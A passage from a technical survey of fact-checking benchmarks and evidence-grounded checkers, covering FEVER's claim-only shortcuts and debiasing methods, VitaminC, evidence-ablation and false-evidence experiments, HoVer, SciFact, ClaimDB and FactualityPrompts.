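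| BERT, product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% |

With standard training, BERT's accuracy fell from about 86% to between 56% and 58%. The checkers still made some use of the evidence, although these scores look close to chance. NSMN had labelled all 239 original pairs correctly. If it had used only the claims, it would have repeated its original label after the evidence changed and been wrong every time. It would also have got exactly one of the two pairs with each new claim right, for a total of 33%. It actually scored 58.7%, so the evidence often affected its answer.

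A good score on the symmetric test doesn't prove that a checker can recognize entailment. In the Roth example, a program that only checks whether the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence gets all four pairs right. The test measures whether a checker responds to changes in the evidence, but those changes are often simple.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies a similar test to a model trained from scratch, keeping the FEVER claim fixed and changing the evidence. The version whose classifier could use the claim text reached about 84% accuracy, but its answers tended not to change with the evidence. A version restricted to the evidence text was less accurate but a better measure of sensitivity to evidence. Choosing a checker by its FEVER accuracy could therefore favor one that depends more on the claim.

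### Training a checker to ignore the shortcut

Schuster and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to claims that break the pattern, such as a Supported claim containing "did not". With these weights, the share of "did not" claims that are Refuted drops from 83% to 35%, close to a third, so the phrase no longer predicts the label. BERT gained 3.3 points on the symmetric test and lost 1.6 on the FEVER development set. Some loss is expected because the development claims contain the same telltale phrases.

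The product of experts used by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues works without a list of phrases. They train a second model that sees only the claim, and during training they multiply its probability for each label by the main checker's:

p(label) ∝ p(label | claim alone) × p(label | claim and evidence)

Suppose there are two labels and a claim contains "failed to". The claim-only model gives Refuted a probability of 0.9 and the main checker gives it 0.5, so the combined probability is 0.9. If Refuted is correct, the training loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, instead of the 0.69 the main checker would have had by itself, so training changes the main checker little. If Supported is correct, the combined probability of the right answer is only 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. The main checker therefore learns most from claims whose wording is misleading. After training, the researchers discard the claim-only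 model.

This method raised BERT's symmetric score by almost ten points without lowering its FEVER score. Debiased focal loss instead shrinks the loss on any example that the claim-only model gets right with high confidence. It raised the symmetric score by 7.5 points but lowered the FEVER score by about 3. Even the best symmetric score, 66%, is 20 points below BERT's development score, so most of the gap remained.

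Thorne and Vlachos instead took trained checkers and trained them further on about 700 symmetric examples. Their scores are not comparable with those in the table because they used a larger release of the symmetric data, with 1,420 pairs. BERT improved from 74.8% to 87.1% on the symmetric test but fell from 86.9% to 78.8% on FEVER, partly because the extra examples include only two of FEVER's three labels. They reduced the drop on FEVER with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. BERT then scored 85.1% on the symmetric test and 82.2% on FEVER.

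For RoBERTa, mixing the 700 examples into the FEVER training data worked nearly as well. Its symmetric score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, and its FEVER score stayed at 88.1%. The extra examples came from the same source as the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the hand-written pairs.

All of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, avoid this by replacing the claim-only model with a very small one, on the theory that a small model learns mostly shortcuts. They trained it on MNLI, a dataset of entailment pairs, and examined 1,000 examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always because the second text contained a negation, and entailment in 51%, usually where the two texts shared many words.

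The word-overlap shortcut depends on comparing both texts, so a claim-only test can't detect it. On pairs built to exploit this shortcut, training with the small model raised BERT's accuracy from 27% to 56% when the first text did not entail the second, but lowered it from 98% to 81% when it did. The average of the two rose by only about 6 points, so much of the apparent gain came from predicting entailment less often.

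### VitaminC: evidence from Wikipedia edits

Writing a full training set of symmetric pairs by hand was too expensive for Schuster and colleagues, but Wikipedia's editors create similar pairs whenever they update a fact. One of the 2019 paper's examples is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title. Her Wikipedia article supported the claim until she won in July 2019, and contradicted it afterward.

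VitaminC is a dataset built from such edits. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes how the dataset's creators took the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles, the articles those refer to and every article used in FEVER, and collected up to 500 recent revisions of each. They later added revisions of articles about COVID-19, for a total of about 200 million revisions. From each revision they kept the changed sentences as they read before and after the edit. A claim about the changed fact can be Supported by one version and Refuted by the other, even if the two differ by a single number.

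The finished dataset has 488,904 pairs of claims and evidence. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), about a third of the pairs (33.4%) use edits that annotators invented. The paper uses the real edits to study numbers, and roughly 47% of those edits change a number. Selecting these from the test data gave 5,227 cases in which the same claim has opposite labels only because a number in the evidence changed.

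To get both labels right when training on such a pair, a checker has to use the part of the evidence that changed, because neither the wording of the claim nor knowledge of the current facts is enough. Thorne and Vlachos's results suggest that this kind of data can help a great deal, since 700 symmetric examples were enough to improve RoBERTa by almost nine points.

VitaminC is less useful for learning to check long documents. In the part used for the study of numbers, each claim comes with one sentence of evidence, with a median length of 26 words, so the checker never has to find the relevant passage.

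### How far memory alone goes

The language models now used as checkers often get no training on FEVER, so they have less opportunity to learn the phrases that give away its labels. But their training data, which includes Wikipedia, is far larger than BERT's, so they may be able to predict whether a claim is true without any evidence.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models to label claims as Supported or Refuted, first without evidence and then with the evidence annotators had selected. The claims came from FEVEROUS, HoVer (whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and Climate-FEVER (which contains real claims about the climate). The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

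| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, claim alone | Llama-3.1-8B, with evidence | Qwen3-32B, claim alone | Qwen3-32B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 55% | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| FEVEROUS | 62% | 76% | 64% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER | 72% | 80% | 82% | 85% |

On Climate-FEVER, Qwen was almost as accurate without the evidence as with it. The results for each label imply that about 70% of these claims share one label, so always giving that label would be about 70% accurate. By balanced accuracy, where a constant answer gets 50%, both models scored about 77% from the claim alone. They seem to know a lot about the climate, so a score of 85% with evidence is weak proof that they read it.

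Without a source, the only correct answer to a question about support is NotEnoughInfo, but Bernardelle and colleagues didn't offer that option. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) included an equivalent option in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, where they gave 500 AVeriTeC claims to Llama 3.1 8B without any evidence. The model answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% and gave another verdict for the rest. The prompt told it to use its own knowledge, so these verdicts followed the instructions. They show how often the model favours a verdict before reading any evidence, which could influence its judgement when it has a source.

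A model's own knowledge helps it judge whether a claim is true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for checking claims using only that knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, when asked directly, had an average ROC AUC of 74.7% over nine datasets, which rose to 77.7% when it was given web search results. The larger GPT-4.1 reached 84.0% without a search. A checker that relies on memory can therefore be good at detecting false statements and still fail to flag a true statement that its source doesn't contain.

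### Removing the evidence

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence, using Supported and Refuted claims from FEVER and three other datasets. A model first gave a verdict and cited the sentences it was based on. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked for a new verdict, and repeated the procedure up to four times. A model that relies on the text should switch to NotEnoughInfo once the remaining text doesn't settle the claim.

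Their scores measure the drop in accuracy relative to the starting accuracy. Converting them back to accuracy gives the share of FEVER claims for which each model still chose the original correct label.

| Model | All sentences present | After first removal | After fourth removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
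| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard training on FEVER | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to abstain (REAL) | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Switches between Supported and Refuted were rare, at most 3% for any model on any dataset, so most of the drop came from answers changing to NotEnoughInfo.

The first removal is an imperfect test of memory because the remaining text could still justify the original label. The procedure deletes only what the model cited, and Llama cited just 69% of the evidence sentences marked by annotators. The annotators had also missed some evidence. If another sentence states the same fact, the model is right to keep its verdict, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out. A valid sentence is less likely to remain by the fourth removal, so Llama's 27% at that point is better evidence of memory than its 47% after the first,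 particularly as Gemini fell to 1% under the same procedure.

The high scores after standard training probably have a different cause. Deng and colleagues excluded NotEnoughInfo claims from their data, so this version of Llama appears to have trained only on claims with a definite verdict. That training would not have taught it to give any other answer. It scored 86% without the cited evidence, not far above the 79% that RoBERTa reached from the wording of claims alone. Shortcuts learned from FEVER could explain much of a result that the paper attributes to memorised knowledge.

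To further support its claim that the model relies on memory, the paper compares the model's internal activity as evidence sentences are removed with its activity when it sees no evidence. On three of the four datasets, the two became more alike as more sentences were removed. That would happen to some extent in any model, since each deletion makes the prompt more like one without evidence.

REAL, the training method in the last row, pairs each claim with two versions of its source. The model must give the usual verdict and citations for the full text, and answer NotEnoughInfo when the evidence has been removed. To avoid penalising correct verdicts, the researchers had three language models look for evidence that the annotators had missed, and counted a sentence as evidence if at least two models selected it.

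The method teaches a model to abstain, and the behaviour carried over to scientific and medical claims that weren't in its training data. But a fall to 1% after the first removal may be too steep, because some of the remaining texts probably still contain valid evidence. On Climate-FEVER the REAL model's initial accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after standard training, so it may also have been abstaining too often when the evidence was present.

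REAL and the symmetric pairs correct different faults. In REAL's training data, a claim with "failed to" is still usually Refuted whenever the evidence is present, so a model could learn to detect whether there is any relevant evidence and then choose between Supported and Refuted from the claim's wording. That model would pass the removal test but fail the symmetric one. The symmetric pairs always include evidence that settles the claim, so training on them doesn't teach a model when to abstain.

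### Supplying false evidence

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to evidence that contradicts the verdict they gave without it. They first asked seven models to judge political and other real-world claims several times without evidence, and counted a verdict as confident if it never varied. If the verdict was correct, they then supplied false evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by replacing names in real evidence or reversing its meaning. If the verdict was wrong, they supplied the real evidence. The table shows how often four of the models changed a confident verdict.

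| Model | Changed a correct verdict after false evidence | Changed a wrong verdict after real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 70% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues want a checker to resist the false evidence, so they rate DeepSeek highest and Llama lowest. A test of entailment would reverse the ranking in the first column, putting Llama first and DeepSeek last, because the correct label depends on the source even when the source is wrong.

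Their overall score, called the margin, is the rate of correcting wrong verdicts plus the rate of keeping correct ones, minus 1. A checker that always followed its source would correct every wrong verdict and keep no correct one, so its margin would be 0. A checker that never changed its verdict would also score 0. To score above 0, a checker has to accept real evidence more often than false evidence, which requires knowledge from outside the source or some ability to recognise invented text. A high margin is therefore useful for judging truth, but in a checker of faithfulness it is a warning sign that the verdicts depend on more than what the source says.

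The changed text doesn't always justify the opposite verdict. Replacing a person's name can leave a passage about someone else that neither supports nor refutes the claim, so the correct label would be NotEnoughInfo. The main experiment had only two labels, so it couldn't distinguish a model that relied on its memory from one that correctly found no contradiction. The researchers used automatic filters and human checks to remove badly formed examples, though. GPT-4o may also have written more direct contradictions than real sources contain, which could explain why Llama followed false evidence more often than real evidence.

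A second experiment avoids the conflict between truth and support. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training and kept only claims that the models got wrong without evidence. They then supplied real sources that justified the correct label, so a model that used them should have changed its answer. Llama3-8B was still wrong on 3% of the claims, and Gemini-2.5-flash on 74%. Llama's score may overstate how well it used the sources, because every claim was true and a model that tended to answer "supported" whenever it was given any evidence would get the same score.

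This paper's remedy is to run the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, and use the more consistent set of answers. This can protect a fact-checker against bad sources, but it is the wrong fix for testing generated text against a document, because it sometimes replaces a judgement about the document with an answer the model gave without reading it.

### Moving the evidence within a long text

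The remaining experiment changes only the position of the evidence. Bernardelle and colleagues placed it at eleven points in texts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, filling the rest with a Wikipedia passage about llamas. The filler is irrelevant to the claims and the evidence is always present, so the text still justifies the original label, and a loss of accuracy means that the model failed to use evidence it had.

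Qwen2.5-7B labelled 82% of the FEVEROUS claims correctly when it received only the evidence. When the evidence was at the very beginning or end of a longer text, its accuracy was between 67% and 76%, depending on the length. When the evidence was in the middle of the longest text, accuracy fell to 52%, which is close to guessing. The model had reached 62% with no evidence, so long irrelevant text seems to have interfered with its use of memorised knowledge too.

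Other models were more robust. Qwen3-32B stayed between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, well above the 64% it scored from the claim alone. Llama-3.1-70B scored as low as 64% with the evidence at one position in the 8,000-token text, compared with 82% when it had only the evidence.

Giving the checker a short relevant passage, or putting the likely evidence at the beginning or end, would address this problem more directly than training on balanced claims or teaching a model to abstain. Both remedies depend on finding that evidence first. The experiment may understate how hard it is to check a real document, where the surrounding text is harder to ignore than a passage about llamas.

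## HoVer, SciFact and ClaimDB: claims that need several documents, scientific papers or databases

FEVER's claims average only 9.4 tokens, and *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 87% of them need only one Wikipedia article. The paper's dataset, also called HoVer, has claims that depend on two to four articles. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which pairs claims with the abstracts of research papers. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from databases too large for a model to read, so a checker has to compute the answer.

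| | HoVer | SciFact | ClaimDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 26,171 | 1,409 | 53,368 |
| Claim writers | Crowd workers | Researchers and students | GPT-5 |
| Source | English Wikipedia | 5,183 abstracts | 80 databases |
| Labels | Supported, Not-Supported | Supports, Refutes, NoInfo | Entailed, Contradicted, Not Enough Info |
| Undecidable claims | Merged with refuted claims | The cited abstract lacks the evidence | Outside the database's subject, hypothetical, or a matter of opinion |

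### HoVer: joining facts from several articles

HoVer's crowd workers started from HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles to answer, and rewrote the questions and answers as claims. They then lengthened some claims by replacing a name with a description from another article. One original claim was that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup. The workers replaced his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" and the car's name with "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives".

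Checking the final version requires four articles. The article on the 1997 season names Carpentier as the best newcomer, and his own article says he raced a Ford Fusion in NASCAR. Bayne's article shows that Bayne drove the same model, and the article on the car gives the year. The claim no longer mentions Carpentier or the Ford Fusion, so a search for its words will probably miss their articles. A checker has to find the season article and Bayne's article first and get the names from them.

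HoVer's annotators initially used FEVER's three labels but could not apply them consistently. For example, one claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, while the evidence described a 2010 film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The evidence seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, 63% of the labels matched the originals. Merging Refuted with NotEnoughInfo raised agreement to 90%, so Jiang and colleagues kept only two labels. HoVer therefore can't test whether a checker can distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't settle.

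The first systems failed mainly at finding the evidence. The top 100 results of a keyword search included every necessary article for 80% of supported claims that need two articles, but for only 16% of those that need four. The official HoVer score requires the correct label and at least one evidence sentence from every necessary article. One version of the 2020 system labelled 73.7% of claims correctly but had a HoVer score of 14.5%, so it gave the right label without complete evidence for about 59% of claims. Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, which helps explain the gap. People scored 81% on a sample of 100 claims.

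*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) also makes systems search for HoVer's evidence, but its main measure is macro F1 on the labels, which can hide the same weakness. Researchers supply the evidence when they want to test only the ability to combine facts. The table compares the 2020 results with those in *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The figures for GPT-4o-mini and ReflectFact are macro F1 and the others are accuracy, but the two measures should be close because the 4,000 development claims are split evenly between the two labels.

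| Checker | Two articles | Three articles | Four articles | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on HoVer, claim alone | 57.5 | 67.7 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| BERT trained on HoVer, with evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with evidence | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| ReflectFact, with evidence | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| People, with evidence (100 claims) | 92.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |

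ReflectFact has GPT-4o-mini replace descriptions with names, split the claim into questions, answer them from the evidence and then give a verdict, rechecking its work along the way. It scored highest of the systems Zhao and colleagues compared, but still below the much older BERT. BERT had the advantage of training on HoVer, where it could learn the labelling conventions and the shortcuts. The evidence improved BERT's accuracy by 22 points on claims about two articles but by only 15 on claims about four.

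GPT-4o-mini's score falls by almost eight points when claims need four articles instead of two, even though it has all the evidence. Splitting a claim into parts can help, but it can also remove the error that the checker should find. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a claim refers to a 2017 American black comedy crime film. An earlier kind of system replaced this description with the title *War Dogs*, which removed the incorrect year from the claim.

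Zhao and colleagues examined a sample of 40 of ReflectFact's mistakes and traced 33 to the stage that splits the claim into questions and answers them. They classed 24 of those 33 as hallucinations. A low score when the evidence is supplied can therefore mean that the model misreported a single fact rather than that it joined the facts incorrectly.

Small checkers seem to struggle particularly with such claims. Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did much worse than OpenAI's o1 on their HoVer sample. Training a small checker on artificial examples that require several steps considerably improved its results.

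### SciFact: claims about research findings

SciFact's claims come from sentences in which one paper cites another. The writers were four experts in processing scientific text, fifteen life science undergraduates and four graduate students. They turned each sentence into up to three claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract, so they couldn't copy the wording of the evidence. An expert then negated some of the claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not". A model that was given only the claims was right 44.5% of the time on a set in which about 41% of the claims are supported, so a claim's wording reveals little about whether the evidence supports it.

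Other annotators compared each claim with the abstract of the cited paper. For example, the claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies is labelled Supports, on the evidence that feeding the drug to adult *Drosophila* extended their lives. Wadden and colleagues point out that a checker has to know that *Drosophila* is a type of fruit fly. It also has to accept a longer life as a sign of slower ageing, which a strict reader might question.

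Other claims need some understanding of statistics. One abstract supports the claim that bariatric surgery improves the resolution of diabetes with a hazard ratio of 9.29 and a 95% confidence interval from 6.84 to 12.62. A ratio above 1 means that diabetes resolved more often after surgery, and because the whole interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation. The checker must know this to interpret the result, but it doesn't have to calculate anything.

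A SciFact label describes the relation between a claim and one abstract. Experts would have to review all the relevant research to decide whether the claim is true overall. When Wadden and colleagues tried their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract that supported using the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir against coronaviruses and another that contradicted the claim, reporting that the drugs had failed.

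The undecidable claims arise naturally, because annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts and labelled the remaining claim-abstract pairs NoInfo. Many of the claims in these pairs are probably true, since a researcher cited the paper to support them, and the evidence may be in the paper's full text.

The 2020 SciFact system had an F1 of 46.5 when it had to find an abstract, select the evidence sentences and choose the label. Supplying the right sentences for every abstract it had correctly retrieved raised F1 to 67.2, and supplying the right abstracts too raised it to 83.3. Errors in selecting sentences therefore lowered F1 by about 21 points and errors in retrieving abstracts by about 16. Most of the remaining 17 points were lost by misjudging the relation between claim and evidence. Finding abstracts is harder in SciFact-Open, which, according to *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), expands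 the collection to 500,000 abstracts.

Some recent experiments make SciFact easier by removing the undecidable claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) also removes claims that involve several documents, leaving 448 of the 809 training claims. Of these, 296 are supported, so always answering "Support" would be correct for 66% of them.

*DeepSciVerify* (2026) shows that the third label makes verification harder on SCITANCE, a related dataset of scientific citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 with two labels but only 81.1 when it also had to recognise insufficient evidence in abstracts. Its score rose only to 82.4 when it could search the full papers for claims it had judged undecidable. The paper's own system, which consults the full text more selectively, scored 86.7. The test has just 91 examples, so the last two scores differ by about four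 claims.

*SciTrue* (2026) reports a still higher score, 96.2, on the development set of another scientific task, SciClaimEval. Its system used a group of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, along with information about how the claims are paired. Someone checking one sentence of a summary has no such information, so the score probably overstates how well the system would do there.

### Related text that doesn't settle the claim

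The choice of text for undecidable claims affects training as well as testing. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the same type of checker on versions of SciFact that differed only in the text paired with these claims. They then tested the checkers on 54 examples in which two annotators had confirmed that the text was related to the claim but insufficient to settle it.

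| Text paired with undecidable claims in training | Insufficient evidence recognised |
|---|---|
| A fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | 0% |
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Similar text found by a search | 69% |
| Cited text that isn't evidence | 68% |
| A mixture of five types | 92% |

The checker trained on the fixed marker scored perfectly when the test used the same marker, but it never recognised real text as insufficient. The checker trained on unrelated text did only slightly better, accepting 57% of the insufficient examples as support. This fits what Thorne and colleagues found with random sentences in FEVER.

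Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the 54 examples without extra training, partly because it overused the "not enough information" label. It gave that label to 45% of the full test, when only 34.5% of the examples should have had it. After training with the fixed marker, it recognised 1% of the 54 examples. Training on the mixture brought this back to 86% and made the model much better at identifying refuted claims. Fine-tuning on badly constructed examples can therefore make a general language model lose its ability to abstain.

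Qiu and colleagues also built undecidable examples from HoVer by removing one fact that the claim needs. A checker trained with the fixed marker recognised none of them as undecidable. Unlike the original HoVer, this version tests whether a checker can detect a missing fact when the remaining evidence looks almost complete.

### ClaimDB: evidence that a checker has to compute

The average ClaimDB claim comes with a database of 11 tables and 4.6 million records. As text, the database would be about 110 million tokens, far more than a language model can take in at once. A checker therefore has to write queries in SQL, a language for searching databases and doing calculations on their data, and base its verdict on the results.

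Theologitis and colleagues started from BIRD, a collection of questions with expert-written SQL queries that answer them. They selected about 6,500 questions whose queries sort or aggregate data, or join at least three tables, leaving out simple lookups. They ran the queries to get the answers, then gave GPT-5 each question with its answer and asked it to write claims that the answer supports or contradicts.

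One question is which California cities have the five lowest enrolments in grades 1 to 12. GPT-5 turned the answer (Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom) into an entailed claim. To check the claim, a model has to find the right tables, add up enrolment for each city, sort the totals and compare the lowest five with the list. But the claim refers to "K-12" enrolment, which normally includes kindergarten. A checker that included those pupils might get a different list because it misunderstood which grades to count, even if its calculations were correct.

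GPT-5 wrote three kinds of undecidable claims. Some concern information the database doesn't record, such as whether most families in Hyampom homeschool their children. Others are hypothetical, such as claims about what would have happened to Pinecrest's ranking if it had opened a new school. The rest are opinions, such as claims about which city has the most nurturing learning environment.

Theologitis and colleagues had three other language models review the claims and discarded any claim that at least one model flagged, about 14% of the total. Human annotators also checked 150 of the claims, and the models caught all four faulty ones. Four faulty claims are too few to establish how many errors remain, although the annotators found no wrong labels among the 150.

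The researchers tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally between the labels, and allowed each model up to 20 queries per claim. Seventeen models scored below 55% accuracy, and GPT-5-mini scored highest at 82.7%. The open models all had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones were all smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

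Size is an important difference from earlier tests with tables. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reached 94.3% on TabFact, whose tables are small enough for a model to read. TabFact also has no undecidable claims, because its creators found them difficult to label accurately, so its scores don't measure how well a model abstains.

Invalid SQL caused only a minority of the best models' failures on ClaimDB. GPT-5-mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99%. A query can run and still return the wrong result, for instance because it uses the wrong column or leaves out a condition. GPT-5-mini mislabeled about 25% of the entailed claims. Judging by its precision and recall for each label, it called nearly all of those contradicted. Faulty queries would likely produce this pattern, since a wrong total or ranking will usually disagree with a true claim.

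A final verdict doesn't show which step went wrong. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses judge models to compare 16 language models separately on splitting claims, gathering evidence and justifying a verdict. It reports large differences between the models' accuracy at verifying claims in fixed datasets and their performance on the whole process. A similar analysis for ClaimDB would need to compare each model's queries with the original queries.

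### Admitting that the database has no answer

The models handled undecidable claims very differently. The table's third column gives the share of these claims that each model recognised, and the last column gives the share of its "not enough info" answers that were right.

| Model | Accuracy | Undecidable claims recognised | "Not enough info" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 78% | 96% |
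| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 11% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 41.6% | 95% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.6% | 98% | 35% |

GPT-4o-mini recognised few undecidable claims, partly because it often gave no answer. Its precision and recall imply that more than a third of its runs ended without a verdict, and runs that exceeded 20 queries counted as failures. It wrongly gave a definite verdict on at most half of the undecidable claims. Qwen3 1.7B answered "not enough info" to almost everything, which helped it on undecidable claims but left it little better than guessing overall. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that proprietary models abstain too rarely and open ones too often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano don't fit this pattern, so the difference may depend more on the particular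 model than on whether it is open.

Two thirds of the undecidable claims are hypothetical or opinions, which a model can often recognise from their wording. The remaining third are about subjects the database doesn't cover, which a model can tell from the names of the tables and columns. None of the claims depends on data that the database should contain but lacks, such as a missing enrolment figure for one school. Models could correctly abstain less often on claims like that, because the gaps are harder to notice.

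Theologitis and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini without access to the databases, and its accuracy fell to 36.7%. This suggests that the model couldn't answer from memorised knowledge, but the wording of the claims could still contain clues. Training a classifier on the claims alone, as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER, would be a better test for these.

### What a generator needs from these abilities

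Unlike a checker, which has to judge every claim it receives, a generator can often avoid the hardest statements. Given the four racing articles, it could state in separate sentences that Carpentier was the 1997 Rookie of the Year and that the Ford Fusion dates from 2006. Only combining such facts into one sentence would require the reasoning that HoVer tests.

When the user supplies the source, the generator doesn't have to search Wikipedia or a collection of abstracts, but it may still miss a passage in a long document. The resulting summary is incomplete, but it is unfaithful only if the generator fills the gap with information from its training data or the summary wrongly states that the document doesn't cover the subject.

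Calculation matters when the generator writes a total, an average or a ranking that isn't in the source. A correct sum can be faithful, like the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy in Rashkin and colleagues' example, but a wrong sum is unfaithful even if every number added is in the source. A generator that answers questions from a large database also has to write correct queries, as a checker does.

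Abstention is the hardest of these abilities to do without, because users often ask for things that the source doesn't contain. The generator then has to leave the detail out or tell the user that it is missing. ClaimDB's instructions give the checker "not enough info" as one of three answers and explain when to use it. A generator writing a summary usually has no such list, so a model that reliably chooses this label as a checker may still add a plausible but unsupported detail when it writes.

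## FactualityPrompts: testing what a model writes after a FEVER claim

A test that supplies the claims to be checked can't show what a model would write by itself. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) introduced FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that gives a language model a FEVER claim as the opening of a text, lets the model continue it, and compares the continuation with Wikipedia. Supported claims serve as factual prompts and Refuted claims as nonfactual ones, so the benchmark also measures whether a false opening leads to more false statements. It doesn't use the NotEnoughInfo claims.

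There are 8,000 prompts of each kind, and it isn't clear where they all came from. Lee and colleagues write that they used FEVER's validation set and removed claims too short to give a model any context. But the FEVER paper lists only 3,333 Supported and 3,333 Refuted claims in that set, and adding the test set would bring each number only to 6,666. The instructions in the code repository from Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) don't explain the difference. Some prompts may be training claims, since FEVER's training set has more than enough with each label. This hardly matters for a model that has never trained on FEVER, but it would help to check for overlap before testing one that has.

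### From a continuation to a score

The model continues a prompt such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath" for up to 150 tokens. The published code scores only the first sentence after the prompt, as Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *REAL Sampling*, a later study that used the benchmark.

A filter then discards text that has nothing to check, such as opinions and small talk. It removes any sentence that contains a question mark or a first-person pronoun ("I", "we" or "us"), or that lacks a named entity (the name of a person, place, organisation or similar thing). The last rule also removes some factual statements. In one of the paper's examples, a model continues the lung cancer prompt with a list of other symptoms, including chest pain, hoarseness and weight loss. That list is worth checking, but the filter would remove it because it contains no names.

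One of the benchmark's two measures checks the remaining sentences against the whole Wikipedia page that FEVER's annotators recorded for the prompt. The other checks them against two sentences from that page: the one that shares the most distinctive words with the continuation, and the one that a language model rates as closest to it in meaning. The repository also builds on a page-search tool from a team in the 2018 FEVER competition, so a score could depend on whether a run uses only the annotated page or adds others.

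The two measures are:

named-entity error = entities in the continuations that are missing from the page / all entities in the continuations

entailment ratio = continuations entailed by the selected sentences / all continuations

A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI predicts whether a sentence entails the continuation. If the sentences neither support nor contradict the continuation, it counts as not entailed, just as NotEnoughInfo counts as unsupported in two-label datasets.

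Suppose the prompt is a claim about the film *The Best of Me*, and the film's page says only that Michael Hoffman directed it and that Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel it is based on. (One of the models in the 2022 study wrongly named Gayle Forman as the novelist.) The four possible continuations below show how the measures work.

| Continuation | Entities missing from the page | Entailed? | True? |
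|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hoffman directed it from a novel by Nicholas Sparks. | 0 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Hoffman directed it from a novel by Gayle Forman. | 1 of 2 | No | No |
| Nicholas Sparks directed it from a novel by Michael Hoffman. | 0 of 2 | No | No |
| James Marsden and Michelle Monaghan play the leads. | 2 of 2 | No | Yes |

Three of the eight entities are missing from the page, so the named-entity error is 37.5%. One of the four continuations is entailed, so the entailment ratio is 25%, although half of the continuations are true. The named-entity error misses the mistake in the third continuation, which has the right names in the wrong roles. The fourth continuation is true, but both measures penalise it because this short page doesn't mention the cast.

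The entity measure also accepts partial matches, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". Applied literally, this rule would accept some wrong names. For example, if a model wrote that Michael Bay directed the film, the first name would match Michael Hoffman's.

### Model size, decoding and false prompts

Lee and colleagues tested five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. The models continue a given text and had not been trained further to act as chat assistants.

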